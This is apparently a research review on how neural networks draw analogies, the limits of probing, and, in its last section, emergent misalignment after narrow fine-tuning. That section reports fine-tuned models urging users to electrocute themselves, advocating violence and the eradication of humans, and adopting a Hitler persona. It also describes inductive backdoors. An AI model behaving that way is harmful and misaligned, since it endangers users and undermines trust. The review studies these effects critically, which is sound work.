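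The energy fell well before the network began to name counterparts correctly. Attention from f to the source rose before that point too. The match in direction improved along with the network's success, both for the trained pairings and for those missing from training. The energy rose again when the network lost the ability.

These measurements fit the explanation well, but they are mostly correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. A causal intervention would be more convincing, such as moving one entity's embedding and checking whether the network's answer changes to the entity that the addition now predicts.

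### Similar signs in pretrained models

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. They put a small analogy in the context. Entity 1 had relation a to entity 2 and relation b to entity 3, while entity 6 had relation a to entity 4 and relation b to entity 7. They matched 1 with 6 in the prompt and asked the model for the match of 3, which is 7.

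This time the researchers measured how the energy changed across layers rather than during training. In both models, it fell in the later layers as the probability of the right answer rose. They found the same trend in Llama models, and in Gemma when it answered 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

This is suggestive, but the energy includes only pairs of counterparts, so it would fall even without any analogy if all the entities moved closer together in the later layers. The longer prompts match every entity except the last, so a model could find the answer by elimination.

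The smaller Gemma model was also sensitive to notation. It gave the right answer a probability of 74 percent with the main prompt, but 27 percent when the researchers wrote the relations and the mapping in the notation of their small-network experiments, and 9 percent when they removed the markers around the entities. In both altered versions, it gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

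### Passing on a property

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, studied the bare argument from analogy, which infers a further property from a shared one. They give this example:

1. A pika has feathers.
2. A finch has feathers.
3. A pika is a bird.
4. Therefore, a finch is a bird.

The network learns the first three statements and has to produce the fourth. A pika is a small furry relative of the rabbit, so two of the premises are false. Xu and colleagues note that "an analogical inference may be factually incorrect", and this doesn't affect the experiment because they count a success whenever the network transfers the property from the source to the target.

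The main proofs apply to a simplified transformer with one attention layer followed by one linear layer. The data consist of many pairs of entities, each pair with its own shared property. All embeddings start at right angles to one another, so no two entities resemble each other before training.

According to the joint-training theorem, a network that learns the shared properties and the further property together will almost certainly reach a point where it fits the training facts closely and transfers the further property correctly in every pair. The proof requires large embeddings, small initial weights, small training steps and enough repetition of the shared-property facts.

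In the proof, the pika and the finch must both lead to the answer "feathers", so early training pushes their representations in the same direction until they are nearly identical. The next layer then learns to answer "bird" for the pika. Because the finch's representation is almost the same, the layer also answers "bird" for the finch.

### Why the order of training matters

Xu and colleagues also proved that the order in which the network learns the same three facts can determine whether the property transfers, even though the network fits all three either way. If it first learns that both animals have feathers and then that the pika is a bird, it predicts that the finch is a bird. If it first learns that the finch has feathers and the pika is a bird, and later that the pika has feathers, its prediction about the finch is no better than chance.

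The proof makes this failure easier to produce because it freezes the attention layer after the first phase of training, so the representations cannot become similar once the missing fact is introduced. But when Xu and colleagues trained all the layers throughout, what the network learned first still dominated and the result was almost the same, with a success rate of 0.67 percent.

They then tested the three schedules on larger networks. The table gives the share of cases in which the property transferred, with the cosine similarity of the two entities' representations in brackets.

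| Network | All facts together | Shared property learned first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.97) | 0% (0.00) |
| 12-layer network, GPT-2 design | 100% (0.995) | 100% (0.80) | 0.7% (0.43) |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

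The first two networks learned from invented symbols. The other three were pretrained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them on sentences such as "Sofa is used for resting" and "Sofa is classified as Furniture", then asked the models for the category of a chair.

The worst schedule is the same for every network, which supports the theory. The results for the pretrained models are weaker evidence, though, because their pretraining data surely included the fact that chairs are furniture. This may explain why the worst schedule still gave success rates of 33 to 53 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ordinary similarity measure did not separate the schedules clearly, so the researchers switched to one that used only the strongest fifth of certain activations. This model's result is less convincing because they chose the measure after the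 ordinary one had failed.

Still, the effect matters to anyone checking a model. Two models can learn from the same archive and fit it equally well, yet extend its decisions to new cases differently because the files came in a different order during training.

### Two-hop reasoning as a kind of analogy

Someone who knows that Ana lives in Lyon and that Lyon is in France can infer that Ana lives in France. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. Xu and colleagues show that the mechanism that produces analogy can also produce two-hop reasoning, although the two look quite different.

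Lyon can be treated as the source of the analogy. The input "Ana" leads to the answer "Lyon". If the training data also contain the seemingly pointless fact that Lyon is Lyon, which Xu and colleagues call an identity bridge, the input "Lyon" leads to the same answer. This shared property makes the representations of Ana and Lyon similar, so the association with "France" carries over from Lyon to Ana.

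The 12-layer network answered 99.7 percent of such questions correctly with identity bridges and 0 percent without them. The one-layer network answered 100 percent correctly with them and 1.7 percent without. A network does not automatically connect Lyon as an answer with Lyon as the start of another question.

This seems to conflict with Minegishi and colleagues' view that composing relations and drawing analogies are different abilities, but the two studies differ in their training data and questions. Minegishi and colleagues trained their network on many composed facts, and each question named both relations. Xu and colleagues included no composed facts in training, and their questions named only the second relation. The studies also define "analogy" differently. Minegishi and colleagues' network has to find an entity's counterpart, while Xu and colleagues' network has to transfer a property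 from one entity to another.

### Transfer without a reason

The bare argument supports inferring a car's colour as much as it supports inferring its price. If Xu and colleagues' mechanism depends only on shared answers in training, it should also transfer unrelated properties.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, using five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They invented people and taught the models a fact about each one, such as the city where the person lived. For a fifth of the people, they added a second fact that always went with the first. In one version, people in Paris spoke French. Other versions gave each city the wrong language, or linked professions to colours, or sports to kinds of music. They then asked the models for the second fact about everyone else.

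Huang and colleagues ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, counting from 0. The average rank of the expected answer was between 0 and 0.13 for the real languages. For the arbitrary links, it was below 2 in 17 of 20 tests. A model that could only identify the five answers of the right type would average 2, so scores such as 1.84 show very little transfer, but others were as low as 0.15. The models therefore picked up arbitrary links, though less reliably than real ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that real links are easier because they agree with what the models have already learned.

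They also worked out why a simple network transfers at all. Consider a table of scores with one entry missing.

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training does not determine x, so its value depends on which solution the network tends to reach. If the network minimises the sum of squares, which here is 3 + x², then x will be 0 and the network will infer nothing about Raul. If it minimises the nuclear norm, which measures how many separate patterns make up a table and how strong they are, then x will be 1. For this table, the square of the nuclear norm is 4 + (1 − x)² when x is at most 1, which is smallest at x = 1, where Raul's row matches Ana's.

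Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer has this second preference if it stores the relevant weights as the product of two matrices, as transformers normally do. A network that merges the two into a single matrix can represent exactly the same answers, but training favours the smallest sum of squares and the network does not transfer.

Their proof also gives a minimum for the correct answer's lead in score over any other answer. If m people in each group have both facts and n have only the first, the lead is at least √(m/n) or 1, whichever is smaller. With m = 1 and n = 3, it is at least 0.58. The formula doesn't depend on whether living in Paris is related to speaking French, so the minimum would be the same if the second fact were "likes jazz".

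### Could either mechanism register a distinction?

Suppose a model learns that two claimants are both pensioners and that the office granted one of their claims. Under Xu and colleagues' mechanism, the model would predict that the other claim is granted too. That prediction could be wrong if the other claimant lives abroad and the benefit is only for people in the UK.

The experiments do not answer this, because no entity in their data has a fact that counts against the transfer, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose each fact adds a vector to an entity's representation, at right angles to the others and with a length equal to the number of times the fact appears in training. If the shared property appears k times and the further property once, the similarity of the two entities should be k/√(k² + 1), which is 0.71, 0.95 and 0.98 for k = 1, 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues measured 0.67, 0.92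 and 0.94 in their one-layer network, close to these estimates.

When k = 1, adding one fact that only the target has would lower the similarity from 0.71 to 0.5, which might weaken the transfer. The drop would be the same whether the new fact was that the claimant lived abroad or that the claimant owned a red car. This mechanism, a form of exemplar-based generalisation, measures how much two cases differ but not whether the differences matter.

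Training could change this if the data included pensioners living abroad whose claims the office had refused. The network could then learn that living abroad lowers the score for "granted". But the simplified networks in these proofs essentially add up the effects of separate features, so they could not handle a fact that helps some claimants and hurts others, such as distance in Bench-Capon's invented benefit. Larger networks don't have this limitation, but they still need cases that show the difference.

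Minegishi and colleagues' network names a counterpart whether or not a good one exists, because every entity in its training has a counterpart and f is the same vector for all of them. When the researchers replaced some of the relations in one group at random, the network's accuracy fell steadily as the match got worse. This shows that the network depends on the shared structure, but not that it can recognise when an analogy fails. If source + f landed far from every entity, the network might spread its probability over many answers, and a checker could treat that as a warning.

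Their relations are also random names, so none of them matters more than another. The network therefore has no way to learn that mass is relevant when comparing the atom to the solar system and temperature is not. Neither mechanism contains anything like a determination rule, which would pick out the features that determine the answer.

Designers can build into a network the assumption that some difference, such as a digit's position, does not matter. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0, then tested the networks on odd numbers. An ordinary network copied 12 percent correctly, because it had never seen a 1 in the last place. A network that applied the same weights at every position copied all of them correctly.

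The transfer here comes from the shared weights, not from similar representations. Sharing weights builds in the assumption that all positions work alike, which happens to be true of copying. But the even numbers fit the rule "copy the first four digits and end with 0" just as well. If that had been the real rule, the ordinary network's failure to extend copying to the last digit would have been correct, and the network with shared weights would have got every odd number wrong.

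### Training with contrasting examples

Researchers can also choose training examples that make the relevant difference hard to ignore. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) did this with picture puzzles. A source row of three panels shows a relation, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes. The target row has two panels, and the network must choose the third from four options so that the row shows the same relation, perhaps as a steady darkening of lines.

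In ordinary training, the three wrong answers were random, so the right answer was often the only one that made any pattern. The network could therefore find it without using the source row. Hill and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with the source row hidden, and after long training it still got 97 percent of the questions right.

In contrasting training, every wrong answer completes the target row by some other relation, so all four answers make sense and only the source shows which relation to use. The network with the hidden source now got 32 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This directly checks that the source contributes to the answer, as the non-redundancy condition for arguments from analogy also requires.

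The contrasts also improved generalisation. On combinations of source and target absent from training, networks trained with contrasts got 83 percent of the harder questions right, compared with 58 percent for those trained on random wrong answers. On values between those used in training, the figures were 93 and 45 percent. All four network designs tested did better on a mixed set of questions when trained with contrasts.

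Bench-Capon's type B data, in which each refused claim failed on exactly one condition, worked for a similar reason. But each of Hill and colleagues' puzzles has a right answer among its four options, so their training does not teach a network to reject an analogy altogether.

Hill and colleagues used their knowledge of the possible relations to write the contrasting answers, but a checker with an archive of unexplained decisions lacks that knowledge. They therefore tried to generate the contrasts automatically in a version of the task that used numbers instead of pictures. The network scored 25 percent, which is chance, when trained with random wrong answers, and 89 percent with handwritten contrasts. Training only on the random answers that most confused the network gave 77 percent, but this fell to 43 percent when the researchers removed any that happened to fit another relation. Training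 on answers from a second network, which learned to invent confusing ones, gave 62 percent.

The puzzle already has a right answer, so the answers such a generator invents are known to be wrong. If a program altered benefit claims in the same way, an experienced official would still have to decide the altered claims.

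## Looking for relational structure inside large language models

Minegishi and colleagues could follow an analogy through their small transformer because they had invented all 20 entities it learned about. Nobody designed the facts in a pretrained language model, so researchers have to work backwards from its activations. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this for three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

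### How the models complete an analogy

Lee and colleagues first removed analogies whose results would be hard to interpret. If a model could not name the author of *1984*, a wrong answer would not be evidence about its ability to complete analogies. If it produced "George Orwell" from "*1984* is to" alone, it could answer without using the first pair. For each model, they then sampled 500 of the remaining analogies that it completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

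They then used attention knockout, which blocks attention to a chosen earlier word from the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle-to-upper layers did much more damage, so the position of "Jane Austen" seems to hold most of what the model needs from the first pair. In analogies the model got wrong, blocking "as" also changed many answers.

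To read what these positions held, the researchers used Patchscopes, a technique that copies an activation into a second prompt and lets the model describe it. The second prompt gives examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ends with "*Persuasion* is to x". They replace the activation at x with the one from "Jane Austen". If the model continues with "author of", they count the relation as encoded.

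Facts about the individual entities were readable whether or not the model had completed the analogy correctly, but the relation was readable much more often when it had. But the second prompt already contains "*Persuasion*", so a model that knows the novel could work out "author of" from an activation that held only Jane Austen's identity. For "*1984*", the prompt also supplies George Orwell. The gap between correct and incorrect analogies is harder to explain this way, although the incorrect ones may involve relations that are harder to name.

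### Encoding a relation and applying it

A model that gets an analogy wrong may have failed to extract the relation from the first pair, or it may have extracted it but failed to apply it to the second. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish these two failures with two experiments on wrong answers, using only the relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

First, they replaced the first pair with the first pair from a correctly completed analogy with the same relation. Then, for the analogies the model still got wrong, they copied the activation of the second entity (Jane Austen) into the position of "as".

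| Errors fixed | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| By copying, among the remaining errors | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| By either, among all errors | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that, for language models, applying a relation is often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. They contrast this with people, who mainly struggle to find the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

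The figures for the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the second row counts only the errors left over from the first. As a share of all errors, copying fixed about 18 to 23 percent. That is also a best case, because the researchers tried copying from every layer to every layer and reported the combination that worked best. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, which makes 2,304 combinations. A stricter test would choose the layers on some analogies and measure the effect on others. It would also copy in an activation from an unrelated analogy as a control, since almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones.

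Still, the copying experiment is evidence that the activation at "Jane Austen" contained enough information to produce the right answer once it was copied to a useful position. Reading the activations could not have supported this conclusion, because it involves no causal intervention. The experiment repaired only failures, so it doesn't show that successful runs send the relation through "as".

### Recognising analogous stories

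Lee and colleagues also gave models a short source story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. The analogous story shared few words with the source, while the distractor had similar nouns but a different structure. The researchers trained probes to distinguish source-analogue pairs from source-distractor pairs. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, the probes were right 82.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

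I'd expect a probe that only measured shared vocabulary to do well here too, because the distractors resemble the source in vocabulary by design.

Lee and colleagues left out the original dataset's random stories, which are neither analogous nor similar to the source. If a probe had labelled those stories "analogous", that would have shown it was detecting a lack of shared words.

Their alignment score is better evidence. They matched each word or piece of a word in the source story to the one in the other story with the most similar activation, and kept the pair only if each was the other's closest match. The score is the number of pairs divided by the length of the shorter story, so six pairs between stories of 15 and 12 words would score 0.5. In one example, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

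When the model chose correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, while in most layers the reverse was true when it chose wrongly. Shared vocabulary should favour the distractor, so it does not easily explain the pattern for correct choices. But nobody altered the alignment to see whether the choice changed, so the alignment may only correlate with correct choices, not cause them.

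### Probes compared with prompted answers

A probe might find an analogy in a model's activations that the model fails to use when asked about it. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps by testing probes and prompted models on the same two kinds of ranking task.

The first task used stories that illustrate proverbs. In one, a new chief executive rushes to buy a start-up and later finds that it costs the company a fortune. An analogous story about someone who burned the turkey by using too much oil illustrates the same proverb about hindsight. A distractor story also features a new chief executive, who wants to change the microchip in a laptop. The second task used rhetorical parallels in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as the phrases meaning "health might be wounded" and "life might die".

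The researchers measured mean average precision, which is higher when the right items are nearer the top of a ranking and reaches 1 when the ranking is perfect. If the only two right items come first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

| Method | Stories | Rhetorical parallels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Llama 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
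| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between passages alone | not tested | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small Llama model encodes rhetorical parallels but cannot use them when prompted, and that it encodes story analogies only weakly. They argue that the agreement between probing and prompting results on stories supports the validity of probing.

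That agreement may mean very little. When prompted, the two Llama models ranked an analogous story above a non-analogous one in only 45 to 49 percent of pairs, no better than chance. A random order of 20 candidates would score about 0.35 if five of them were analogous, and about 0.18 if only one were. The prompted models may therefore have been guessing in both tasks, perhaps because models this small could not follow a request to score 20 candidates. If the probes ranked similar sets of stories, their score of 0.35 was also close to chance.

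### A probe that may have measured distance

The result for rhetorical parallels has a different problem. Augustine usually put parallel phrases close together, so a program that used only the number of words between two passages scored 0.98, higher than the probe. Adding the activations to the word distance raised the score only from 0.9843 to 0.9845.

The probe could have inferred how far apart passages were from their activations. The researchers ran each whole sermon through the model before taking the activations for each passage, and neighbouring passages share most of their preceding text. The prompted models lacked this information because the researchers shuffled the candidates. The comparison between 0.93 and 0.18 was therefore between methods with access to different information.

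None of this proves that the probe relied on distance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well without using distance, so the wording of the passages must contain plenty of evidence, some of which the probe may have used. To test this, researchers could choose wrong candidates that are as close to the original passage as the right one, or run each passage through the model separately. If the probe still scored well, distance could not be the reason.

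This kind of confound is common. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that appears to detect a word's grammatical category but may only identify the word itself. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect "claimant of pensionable age" in a benefits model might only detect that the file mentions a pension.

### Why readable information may go unused

Even an unconfounded probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Each transformer layer adds its output to those of earlier layers, so information can remain after the model has stopped using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, calls this "leftover" information.

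In a small experiment, Huang and Chang (2025, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*) trained an image model to count shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the activation at any one shape more than 90 percent of the time, but replacing that activation with one from an image with a different total did not change the model's answer.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes decoded the total poorly, but changing the activations affected the answer. Copying the activation of a square from an image with two shapes into an image with only one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square looked the same in both. Using probes alone would have meant looking for the mechanism in the wrong layers.

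In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found a similar split for relations between words in four language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for the attention heads that most affected the answers, and separately for those that represented a relation such as "opposite of" in the same way across English, French and multiple-choice questions. In each model, the top 20 heads of one kind included at most four of the top 20 of the other.

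They then added the output of each set of heads to a model that was about to translate "salty" into French. When the outputs came from ordinary English questions about opposites, both sets pushed the model towards "sweet". When the outputs came from multiple-choice questions, the heads that drive answers made the model more likely to print an opening bracket, while the other set still pushed it towards "sweet". The model contains a fairly abstract version of "opposite of", but it normally answers using a version more tied to the question's format. A checker who found the abstract version with a probe could easily expect the model to generalise more widely than it does.

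### What interventions add

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much an intervention adds to a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, and removed selected features while Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive, judged statements.

Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The gap narrowed to 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

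In one test, removing the features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". The features affect the output, but removing them pushed the model towards "false" without making it more accurate. An intervention can thus show that a feature has an effect without showing what the feature represents.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. Its probes could recover people's preferences from a model's activations, and its interventions on parts of the model could change the verdict. These results do not establish that the model used the direction found by the probe to reach its verdict. Establishing that would require an intervention that changes the same information the probe reads and changes the output as the proposed criterion predicts.

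### Extracting a criterion and testing it on new cases

Researchers who think they have found a criterion inside a model can write it down and test it on cases they did not use to find it. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for relations in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. For each relation, they fitted a simple calculation that turns the model's representation of one thing into the related thing, such as a capital city into its country. They then applied each calculation to the subjects of all the other relations.

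Many of the calculations also worked for relations they were not fitted to. One fitted to the gender associated with occupations did about as well on the gender associated with university degrees. Similarly, the calculations for the country of a capital city and the country of a food extracted the same broad property, "country of". If the researchers had tested only on new capital cities, they would have described this property too narrowly.

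Such a success may have an explanation that doesn't involve a relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured what a model tends to associate with a name after the neutral words "is known for". Across 28 relations, this measure correlated at 0.74 with how well each relation's own calculation reproduced the model's answers. The calculation for capitals may work well largely because the model already associates "France" with Paris.

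*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) tests written rules more directly. It breaks down a model of patients' disease histories into features and writes short rules to predict when 7,167 of them are active. On held-out data, the median rule scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Rules about a single medical event were almost perfect. Those that combined an event with the patient's other illnesses scored 0.51, and those that also involved timing scored 0.32. The method was therefore weakest for conditions that combine several facts, like the condition on distance and patient type in Bench-Capon's invented benefit.

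Another approach is to train a second language model to describe the first one's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The second model named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the activations. *PRISM* (2026) attempts the broader task of recovering a whole list of instructions that a model is following.

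When the success rate is only 21 percent, a checker needs to know which descriptions to believe. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an activation oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. Having it score each answer on a prepared list worked better. For a benefits model, the checker would have to put the right criterion on that list, and so would still have to think of it first.

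### Whether the criterion should govern

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is the fullest attempt to extract a criterion from a model and test it on new cases. It examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Probes showed that the model encoded both fragment length and methylation, which is a pattern of chemical marks on the DNA. Nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to classify patients, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, which researchers had not previously linked to the disease.

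Goodfire then built a simple classifier from fragment-length measurements and tested it on 25 people from a different study. It scored a random patient higher than a random healthy person 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 55 percent for a classifier that used only methylation. With so few people, the 78 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 95 percent.

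This tests whether fragment length predicts the disease in new people, but not directly whether the original model relies on it. The simple classifier learned from the patients' diagnoses, so it could succeed even if the original model doesn't use fragment length. A more direct test would compare the two models' predictions for the same new people, especially those for whom fragment length and methylation suggest opposite diagnoses.

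Even if the model relies on fragment length, doctors would still need to know whether they should rely on it too. Shorter fragments might result from the disease or from how a clinic collected and stored the blood. Goodfire acknowledges that it cannot distinguish these causes with its methods and that establishing a biological mechanism will take experiments.

Lee and colleagues avoided this question by choosing relations with a single correct answer, so "author of" was the right relation by design. Lawyers can rarely do this. In Sunstein's example of the copilot who refused to fly, an investigator might show that a model's ruling for the airline depends on representing the copilot as having disobeyed a job-related order. Even if changing that activation reversed the ruling every time, the court would still have to decide whether disobedience matters more than the copilot's reasonable belief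 that the plane was unsafe.

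## Fine-tuned models that generalise further than their examples

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside the training examples, although engineers usually expect little beyond that task to change. The examples in these experiments fit the narrow criterion the trainers had in mind, but they also fit much broader ones, and the model's later behaviour matches one of those instead.

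### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the tasks had not asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humans.

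The researchers also trained comparison models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither kind showed the effect. The educational version is the more informative control because those models also learned to write flawed code, so the difference presumably comes from what the request implied about the reason for the flaws.

How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original study found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards, but only 6 percent on 48 they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and confirmed the effect. The largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, was on a test of deception.

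They then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, training each separately on secure and insecure code and asking it to complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun and then shooting them. But only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in only one run.

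Domingues and colleagues don't count a bad answer as emergent misalignment if it falls within the training subject, such as more bad medical advice from a model trained to give it, or if it is bad only because the model has become less capable. They also fine-tuned control models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models showed almost no misalignment, so the content of the answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself.

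### Bird names and sports teams

The broader criterion need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The examples fit both "use the old name for a bird" and the broader criterion "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would".

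Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report many more cases like this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated methods to find or write sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each set, and kept the 6,575 sets that produced one of eight chosen side effects. The nineteenth-century persona was one of the eight, and 85 percent of the sets that produced it also did so in all five other models tested. Because the researchers searched for these sets, the total does not show how often ordinary training data have such effects. Many of the effects were modest.

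*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, January 2026) shows how hard it is to guess the broader criterion in advance. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

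Terry then asked nine questions fixed in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage or the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers. Both copies' answers differed from the original model's, but they had shifted in similar ways and without a clear political direction. For example, both copies gave more support to gun rights and to abortion. The original model had put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the copies spread theirs much more widely.

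The hypothesis failed, but the training still had effects beyond its examples. Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any, or may simply have become less coherent. A third copy trained on teams from every region would help show whether geography played any part. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable control on three other models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained 24 traits, such as cooperation and narcissism, one at a time and measured the effect on the rest. The average effect of training on other traits predicted the side effects of a given run fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58. Much of what changes after fine-tuning may therefore have little to do with the examples' subject.

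### Similarity to the examples

One explanation of emergent misalignment is exemplar-based generalisation, in which the new behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested this with 822 user questions that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far the model's activations for each question lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

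The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best result. In three of the four datasets (all except insecure code), the closest questions were also the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers.

Li and colleagues found further evidence by rewriting bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, so that the examples no longer looked like ordinary questions. Changes of format like this one lowered the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model at once, but that the length of the responses largely explained the apparent cure.

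Similarity to the training examples can explain which questions a behaviour spreads to, but not what form it takes there. A question about a marriage may be similar to the training data, but a model that only copied its examples of flawed code would answer with more flawed code. To give cruel advice instead, the model needs some description that covers both the code and the advice.

### A simpler overall rule

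"Do harm" is a shorter description of the training examples than "do harm only when writing code". *Follow the Gradient* summarises an argument that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, fits the training data with less error, and had more influence on the model's predictions in pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that misalignment usually rose as the error on the training data fell.

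This would also explain the result of the educational control. Giving flawed code to a user who wants it for teaching does no harm, so those examples no longer fit "do harm".

The timing is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps during 40 steps of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task by step 8 and was not yet detectably misaligned. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93 percent of the task first. The narrow behaviour therefore came before the broad one, whereas small networks in other experiments tended to find the simpler solution first. The explanation could still hold if models settle on the broad rule only after enough training, or if the broad change began earlier but was too small to reach statistical significance.

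These results suggest stopping training early as a practical remedy. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it this way while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

### A persona that would have produced the examples

The third explanation is that fine-tuning changes which persona, or character, the model adopts. According to the persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker in pretraining, and later training selects among them. Someone who adds security flaws to a stranger's program without disclosing them is probably malicious in other ways, and someone who uses outdated bird names probably lived long ago.

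OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o's activations associated with a misaligned persona. There is also evidence from prompting without fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. No single fact called for bad behaviour, so the change must have come from the person the facts described together.

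Misaligned models misbehave in different ways, which suggests that they have not all adopted the same evil persona. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in how much they deceived, discriminated or gave dangerous advice. Li and colleagues looked for a shared cause in the activations. When they removed the direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. When they instead removed from that model the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 percent.

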